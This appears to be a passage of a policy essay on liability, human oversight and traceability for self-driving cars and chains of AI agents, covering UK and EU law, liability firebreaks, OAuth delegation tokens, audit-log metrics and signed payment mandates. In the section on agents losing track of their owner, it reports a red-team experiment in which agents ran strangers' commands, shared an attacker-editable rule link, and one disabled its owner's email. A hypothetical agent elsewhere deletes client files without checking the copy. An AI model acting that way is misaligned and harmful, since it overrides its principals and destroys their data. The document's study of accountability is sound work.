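| An authorised car is driving itself with no user-in-charge | The authorised self-driving entity, with a licensed operator overseeing the journey |

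The authorised self-driving entity is the company that answers to the government for how the car drives, typically the car's manufacturer or software developer. The licensed operator can be the same company or a different one, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) explains. Victims claim compensation mainly from insurers under an earlier law, according to CMS's guide *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

Despite the immunity, the user-in-charge still has to pay tolls, and she can be liable for where the car is parked if she chooses to leave it there. She loses the immunity if she tampers with the car to make it drive itself where it is not authorised to. She also has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that any transition period had not ended, so she will probably depend on the car's records.

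The request to take over could recreate a crumple zone. Someone who has been reading for an hour may need time to understand the traffic around her, and a short transition period would make her responsible before she had any real control. The Act reduces this risk by preserving her immunity if the harm results from certain breaches of the car's authorisation requirements. How well this works will depend on the detailed rules.

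The Act would not have protected McGee, because Autopilot is driver assistance and he had to watch the road. It would not have covered Vasquez either, because the car was experimental. The Act removes the duty to supervise only where the government has found that a car can drive without supervision. Ordinary driving law still applies to the riskier cars that automate driving but need supervision.

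The new rules are not yet in force. The government first aimed for 2026 (Van Fleet World, *Self-driving vehicles to be on British roads by 2026*), but now plans to put the Act into effect in 2027 (*Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*). In September 2026 the government still had to make detailed regulations, according to Carrilho (2026), and was consulting on the safety principles for authorising cars (ITS UK, *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles*, 2026).

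A similar rule for AI agents would make the developer answer for whatever an agent did in a mode the developer had described as safe to use without supervision. This rule would be harder to apply, because a government can test a car against traffic law, but there is no agreed standard for how well an agent has carried out an instruction like "keep storage tidy".

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

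Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. They must, as appropriate, enable the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override or disregard that output, and stop the system safely.

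| | Automated Vehicles Act | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Cars authorised to drive themselves | High-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants |
| What the person does | Takes over when the car asks | Watches for problems and can override or stop the system |
| What the company must do | Make the car drive safely and legally without supervision | Make effective supervision possible |
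| Effect on the person's liability | Gives immunity from most driving offences while the car drives itself | None directly |

Article 14 requires providers to consider how a real person will behave in the supervisor's seat, something Uber and Tesla arguably neglected. Anthropic argues that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action. Article 14 is broadly compatible with that view, since it describes what supervisors must be able to do and generally doesn't specify when they must do it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer approvals, but its experiment gives independent reasons to doubt that a long series of them protects anyone.

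The article's weakness is that awareness of automation bias may not be enough. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent the bias, and that it affects experts as well as beginners. A provider could therefore warn supervisors about it, give them a stop button, and still leave them unable to catch most errors. To show that oversight is effective, the provider would have to test supervisors with known errors, much as Anthropic's researchers did with a dangerous command.

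Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most cases, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A second check helps if the two people notice different things. But Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well as individuals, and two people who trust the software may confirm the same wrong match.

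## Who answers when one agent passes a task to another, and how can that be traced?

A supervisor can only check work she can see. When her agent hands part of a task to a second agent, and the second hands part of it to a third, she may not know the third exists.

Suppose the office's "keep storage tidy" task involves three agents, each run by a different firm. The office's assistant passes the backups to a storage agent. To save space, the storage agent asks an archiving agent to replace the old spreadsheets with compressed copies. The archiving agent compresses the client's accounts and deletes the original without checking that the copy opens. The copy won't open, and reconstructing the accounts costs $40,000.

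*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how agents should hand over work, explains why it is hard for the firm at the start of such a chain to monitor the agent at the end. The assistant's firm has a contract with the storage firm but none with the archiving firm. The storage firm may want to keep its suppliers secret from its customers. The firms may also use different monitoring systems.

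They propose that each agent check the next one's work and send a signed summary back up the chain. The assistant would then monitor how well the storage agent monitors the archiving agent. This keeps the checking manageable, but it works only if every summary includes what matters. In this case, the summary "Compressed 212 spreadsheets" would have been accurate but would have hidden the loss.

Later agents may also treat a request as already approved. Organisation theorists use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that people carry out without scrutiny. Tomašev and colleagues argue that AI agents have a broad one, because a model usually complies with any request that doesn't break a firm safety rule. In a chain, each agent can become an "unthinking router" that passes a mistake along. The instructor approved only the words "keep storage tidy", but the archiving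 agent received a precise order to replace files, with no sign that another agent had come up with it.

### The liability firebreak

For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose a "liability firebreak". At a point set in advance by contract, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. They want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database.

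Suppose the contracts place a firebreak where the storage agent hands the spreadsheets to the archiving agent, and the storage agent accepts liability. Because an AI agent has no money, its acceptance matters only if the storage firm has agreed to be bound by it. If it has, the storage firm could not defend itself by blaming the archiving firm, though it could try to recover any money it paid from that firm afterwards.

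The promise is also worth only as much as the storage firm can pay. A start-up with $5,000 in the bank can promise to cover a $40,000 loss, but it can't pay that much. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that whoever takes on a task deposit a stake beforehand and lose it if a dispute goes against them. A $500 stake would cover little more than 1% of this loss, while a full stake would tie up $40,000 for a job that might earn $2. Insurance, which they also recommend, is more practical, but an insurer would need to know how often such agents destroy something valuable.

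As an invented example, suppose the storage firm charges $2 for a job that carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $40,000 loss. Its expected loss is $4, so it would be foolish to accept liability at that price. If the archiving service kept the originals for 30 days as a firebreak, a mistake might cost only $200 in staff time, and the expected loss would fall to 2 cents. A firm that has to accept liability therefore has a strong reason to choose suppliers whose mistakes it can reverse.

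The other option, stopping to ask, is less reassuring. A firm would most likely choose it for the riskiest jobs, where accepting liability costs the most. On Monday morning, the instructor would find a request to let an archiving service she has never heard of process 212 spreadsheets. If she clicked "approve", as most people do, the storage firm could say that she had authorised the work. This option could overload people with requests and put them in a chain merely to absorb liability, and Tomašev and colleagues warn against both.

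A better request would say that the service will delete the originals and that no other copy will remain. The instructor could answer such a request from what she knows about the client's files. The storage firm should also stay liable for anything its request left out or got wrong.

Tomašev and colleagues have not tested the firebreak design. It would also bind only the firms that agreed to it, so the client could still claim against the office.

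### How the law treats human subagents

The firebreak's two options resemble two arrangements in American agency law. With the principal's express or implied permission, an agent may appoint a subagent to do part of the work. The agent then answers to the principal for what the subagent does. An agent may instead recruit somebody to work for the principal directly. The agent is then generally not responsible for that person's conduct, but may be liable for choosing carelessly.

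An agent that accepts liability is like a person who appoints a subagent, while one that asks for new authority is like a person who recruits somebody for the principal. When people delegate, a court may have to decide after a loss which arrangement applied. A firebreak would settle this before the work begins.

The comparison has limits because AI agents are not legal persons, so the chain of legal responsibility runs between the firms behind them. The number of firms therefore matters more in law than the number of agents. If one firm ran all three agents, the hand-overs would not change whom the office could sue.

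Human agents also have to consider what the principal wants. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to her, that the principal wants her to act. The archiving agent had received nothing from the instructor. A careful person in its position might have asked whether the office had another copy.

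*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) applies American negligence law to chains of AI agents. A business that chooses its first agent carelessly could be liable for negligent selection. Once that agent starts choosing others, Gabison and Xian think a claim for negligent supervision is more likely, but they point out that subagents are harder to monitor and control than the first agent. A business can hardly supervise an agent it doesn't know about, so a court might instead ask whether it should have let the first agent recruit others at all.

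If several firms contributed to the loss and a court cannot separate their contributions, it may hold each liable for the full amount. The office could then collect all $40,000 from the storage firm, which would have to pursue the others for their shares. This protects the office if the archiving firm is bankrupt, but the storage firm may have to pay for another firm's mistake.

Gabison and Xian also object to placing all liability on the coordinating agent, because this would give nobody a reason to improve the subagents. A firebreak partly avoids the problem, since the storage firm can try to recover its money from the archiving firm. That works only if their contract allows it and the archiving firm can pay.

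Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the idea that no agent can make promises on another's behalf. Each agent is responsible for the requests and results it chooses to accept. The storage agent did not have to accept the archiving agent's work, so it cannot pass the blame along. Tomašev and colleagues reach the same conclusion through contracts.

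Burgess and the firebreak approach differ over the instructor's responsibility. Burgess gives an agent's owner ultimate responsibility for it and the end user final responsibility for using the chain at all, while a firm that accepts liability at a firebreak in effect insures the user against the chain's failures. Burgess's position is reasonable for a user who knows what she is relying on, but harsh on this instructor, who chose an assistant and did not know that an archiving agent was involved.

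### When agents lose track of their owner

All these rules assume that each chain starts with an identifiable person who has the right to give the instruction. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, agents often failed to distinguish that person from anyone else who contacted them. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and controlled its permissions. But agents carried out file commands for strangers when the requests seemed harmless, even if the requests did nothing for the owner. They tended to satisfy whoever had spoken most recently, urgently or forcefully.

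Confusion about ownership could also spread between agents. A stranger persuaded one agent to store a link to a set of rules that the stranger could edit. The agent then shared the link with a second agent without being asked. If the second agent had acted on those rules, a log that began with the first agent would have left out the person who wrote them.

Contact between agents sometimes helped. When a researcher asked two agents to move a file, one refused and the other complied. The first then warned the second about the pattern of requests, and the second adopted a more cautious policy. In another case, two agents correctly rejected a message from someone impersonating their owner, but both relied on the owner's account on the chat service Discord for confirmation, so their agreement would have been worthless if an attacker had taken over that account.

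Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault when an agent disabled its owner's email to protect a stranger's secret. The stranger had asked for help, the owner had not restricted access, the software's developers had allowed the agent to run any command, and the model's provider had trained a model that complied when pressed. The researchers don't choose between these parties. The stranger seems most to blame if he knew what might happen, but the owner and the developers could have prevented the damage whoever made the request.

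Because the researchers were trying to cause failures, the experiment does not show how common such confusion is. But any language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's message as the same kind of text, so it cannot reliably authenticate either. Proof of who gave an instruction therefore has to come from outside the model.

### Credentials that name everyone in the chain

OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a program access someone's account without knowing the password, can provide that proof. The program receives a token that identifies the account and sets out what the program may do there. An extension called token exchange lets a program trade its token for a new one before the next program takes over.

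The new token can name both the instructor and the agents. Its "sub" (subject) field identifies the person on whose behalf the program acts, and its "act" (actor) field identifies the program now acting. Earlier programs appear in "act" fields nested inside the first. In the office's chain, the tokens could look like this:

| Token held by | Subject | Current actor | Earlier actors | What the token permits |
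|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The instructor | Assistant | None | Reading, writing and deleting in all the office's storage |
| Storage agent | The instructor | Storage agent | Assistant | Reading, writing and deleting in the backup folder |
| Archiving agent | The instructor | Archiving agent | Storage agent, assistant | Reading the backup folder and saving compressed copies |

The permissions narrow at each step. With the third token, the archiving agent could not have deleted the accounts. The storage agent would have had to delete the originals itself, and could have tested the copies first.

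Tomašev and colleagues recommend this narrowing for every handover. They would also limit which permissions an agent may pass on and cancel tokens along the whole chain if one agent behaves suspiciously. Cancelling every token would help an instructor whose order to stop might otherwise reach only the first agent.

Current standards treat the names in the list of earlier actors as "informational only" and provide no cryptographic proof of the path a task took, as Addepalli (2026) explains in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chain for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. The archiving agent's token could therefore list the assistant without proving that the assistant was involved.

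In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a June 2026 draft that develops the same idea, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues propose rules for preserving and checking the chain. Their six versions differ in how much of the chain a token discloses, from all of it to only the current actor. Partial disclosure would suit a storage firm that wants to hide its suppliers, but somebody would still need to keep the full chain in case of a dispute.

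Delegation is also harder to trace when the chain crosses company boundaries. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent such delegation across several common types of token. Both proposals are drafts, so a firm cannot yet assume that another firm's tokens will preserve the names it needs.

### Measuring how much of a chain a log recovers

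After the accounts disappear, an investigator would start with the program that deleted them and work back to whoever gave the instruction. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures of how far back she can trace an action using a log. Both cover only actions relevant to the rules under investigation, such as deletions, payments and approvals.

Attribution completeness is the share of those actions for which the log recovers the whole chain:

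attribution completeness = actions with a fully recovered chain ÷ all relevant actions.

Attribution chain depth is the average number of links the log recovers. For each action, the count starts with the program that acted and stops at the first gap:

attribution chain depth = total links recovered before any gap ÷ all relevant actions.

Suppose the office's log covers four actions but has no entry for the hand-over from the storage agent to the archiving agent.

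| Action | True chain, starting with the program that acted | Links in the chain | Links recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a list of folders | Assistant, instructor | 2 | 2 |
| Moving duplicate backups | Storage agent, assistant, instructor | 3 | 3 |
| Emptying a temporary folder | Storage agent, assistant, instructor | 3 | 3 |
| Deleting the accounts | Archiving agent, storage agent, assistant, instructor | 4 | 1 |

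The investigator can recover three of the four chains in full from the log, so attribution completeness is 3/4, or 0.75. The chain depth is (2 + 3 + 3 + 1)/4, or 2.25, compared with 3 if nothing were missing. For the deletion, the investigator knows only that the archiving agent did it. The log also shows that the instructor gave the assistant a task and that the assistant passed it to the storage agent, but nothing connects those entries to the deletion.

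If the log instead lacked the entry linking the instructor to the assistant for the deletion, completeness would still be 0.75. But the log would show three links of that chain, so the depth would rise to 2.75 and the investigator would know which three firms to question.

Neither measure accounts for how serious an action was. A system can score 0.75 even if the missing chain is the only one that matters. Longer chains can raise the average depth even when they are incomplete, so the average needs to be compared with the true depth. Investigators don't know the true chain after an accident, so both measures are more useful for testing a logging system in advance.

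If the record omits a layer, the trail breaks, even if that layer only passed the task on. Tracing a task therefore gets harder as layers are added, whereas control depends mainly on how much each layer decides.

Current tools have trouble tracing the earlier agents in a chain of delegation. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that some of them built. It intercepts each action before it happens, which adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Aegis records the program that acted and details of the session, but only part of the chain of agents behind the action. It also signs its records and links them together so that an investigator can detect later changes. Signing an ordinary log after an incident cannot show whether someone had already altered it.

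Reconstructing a missing chain afterwards is much harder. Another of their methods hides statistical signals in each agent's writing to help an auditor work out which agent wrote what. When the researchers removed the agents' names, the method identified the right agent 21.5% to 24.5% of the time, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. That is too unreliable to decide who should pay $40,000, and a deleted file leaves no writing to examine. Nian and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence comes from their own tools and that they have not yet fully audited a working system.

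### Signed approval for purchases

When an agent buys something for a customer, the shop needs to know whether she approved the purchase. Google launched its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide evidence of that approval. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two signed authorisations called mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the seller. The payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the firms that handle the payment.

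| | Buyer present | Buyer absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer approves | The final order and payment | Limits that the order and payment must meet |
| When the agent settles the order | Before she approves | After she approves |
| Who signs the final order | The buyer | The agent, with a key tied to her approval |
| What the seller checks | That she approved this order | That this order falls within her limits |

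Suppose the storage agent needs more space. If the instructor is present, she can approve a particular plan at $18 a month, which leaves the agent no discretion over which plan to buy. If she is going to be away, she can approve in advance any plan of at least 2 terabytes from either of two named suppliers, for up to $20 a month. The agent can then choose any plan within those limits.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a buyer who asks an agent to order two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Before she leaves, the agent must repeat the task back as it understands it, and she must confirm it, for instance with a fingerprint. A seller that isn't sure it can meet her needs can require her to return and confirm the details.

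AP2 treats the shopping agent as a possible attacker. The screen where the buyer approves a mandate and the checks by sellers and payment firms must therefore run on ordinary code, with no language model. The specification recommends that advance approvals expire as soon as the task allows. An agent may not present another advance approval unless the seller or payment firm has rejected the previous attempt, so that it cannot use one approval for several orders.

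The first version of AP2 covered only purchases with the buyer present. Version 0.2, which the payments company Eco dates to April 2026, added purchases made without the buyer present. Google has handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group, so that the protocol does not depend on one company's platform.

Card networks are building similar systems. Mastercard developed one called Verifiable Intent with Google and has also contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, according to the Universal Commerce Protocol Blog. Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive* explains that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop verify which agent is contacting it, while AP2 also covers what the buyer authorised.

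Version 0.2 of AP2 does not yet cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. If the storage agent asked a purchasing agent to find the plan, the firms would need their own way to link the second agent to the instructor's approval.

The AP2 protocol provides evidence that payment networks can use when they set their own liability rules, but it does not determine who pays for a mistake. PayPal describes accountability under AP2 as belonging to real-world parties such as the user, the merchant or the card issuer, "and not the agent". PayPal's examples do not include the firm that built the agent, even though a fault in that firm's software could cause the wrong purchase.

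### When an authorised action is not what the instructor meant

Suppose the agent buys a 2-terabyte plan for $18 a month from one of the approved suppliers, but the plan stores files in a country where the client's contract forbids keeping them. Every signature is valid and the order meets every limit, but the instructor hadn't thought to mention the country. The mandates prove that she approved the limits, not whether she should have mentioned the country or the agent should have asked.

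The same is true of the deleted accounts. A log could recover the full chain in every case, and the tokens could show that each agent had permission for what it did, but neither would show that anyone wanted to lose the only copy. Valid permission doesn't even show that the agent was following its instructions. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an outsider can trick an agent into misusing credentials it legitimately holds.

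Records are more useful if they include the wording of each hand-over as well as the names. In the office's chain, an investigator might find these three instructions.

| From | To | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Instructor | Assistant | "Keep storage tidy" |
| Assistant | Storage agent | "Reduce the space used by backups" |
| Storage agent | Archiving agent | "Replace the old spreadsheets with compressed copies" |

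The storage agent was the first to ask for the originals to be replaced, so the storage firm has to explain why. The archiving firm has to explain why its agent deleted a file without testing the copy. The assistant's firm has less to answer for, although its agent could have passed on a warning about client records.

The wording still doesn't show what the instructor meant by "tidy". Only she can say, and once the accounts are gone she has a good reason to remember a narrower meaning. If the assistant had asked her before starting work and logged her answer, that would be much better evidence.
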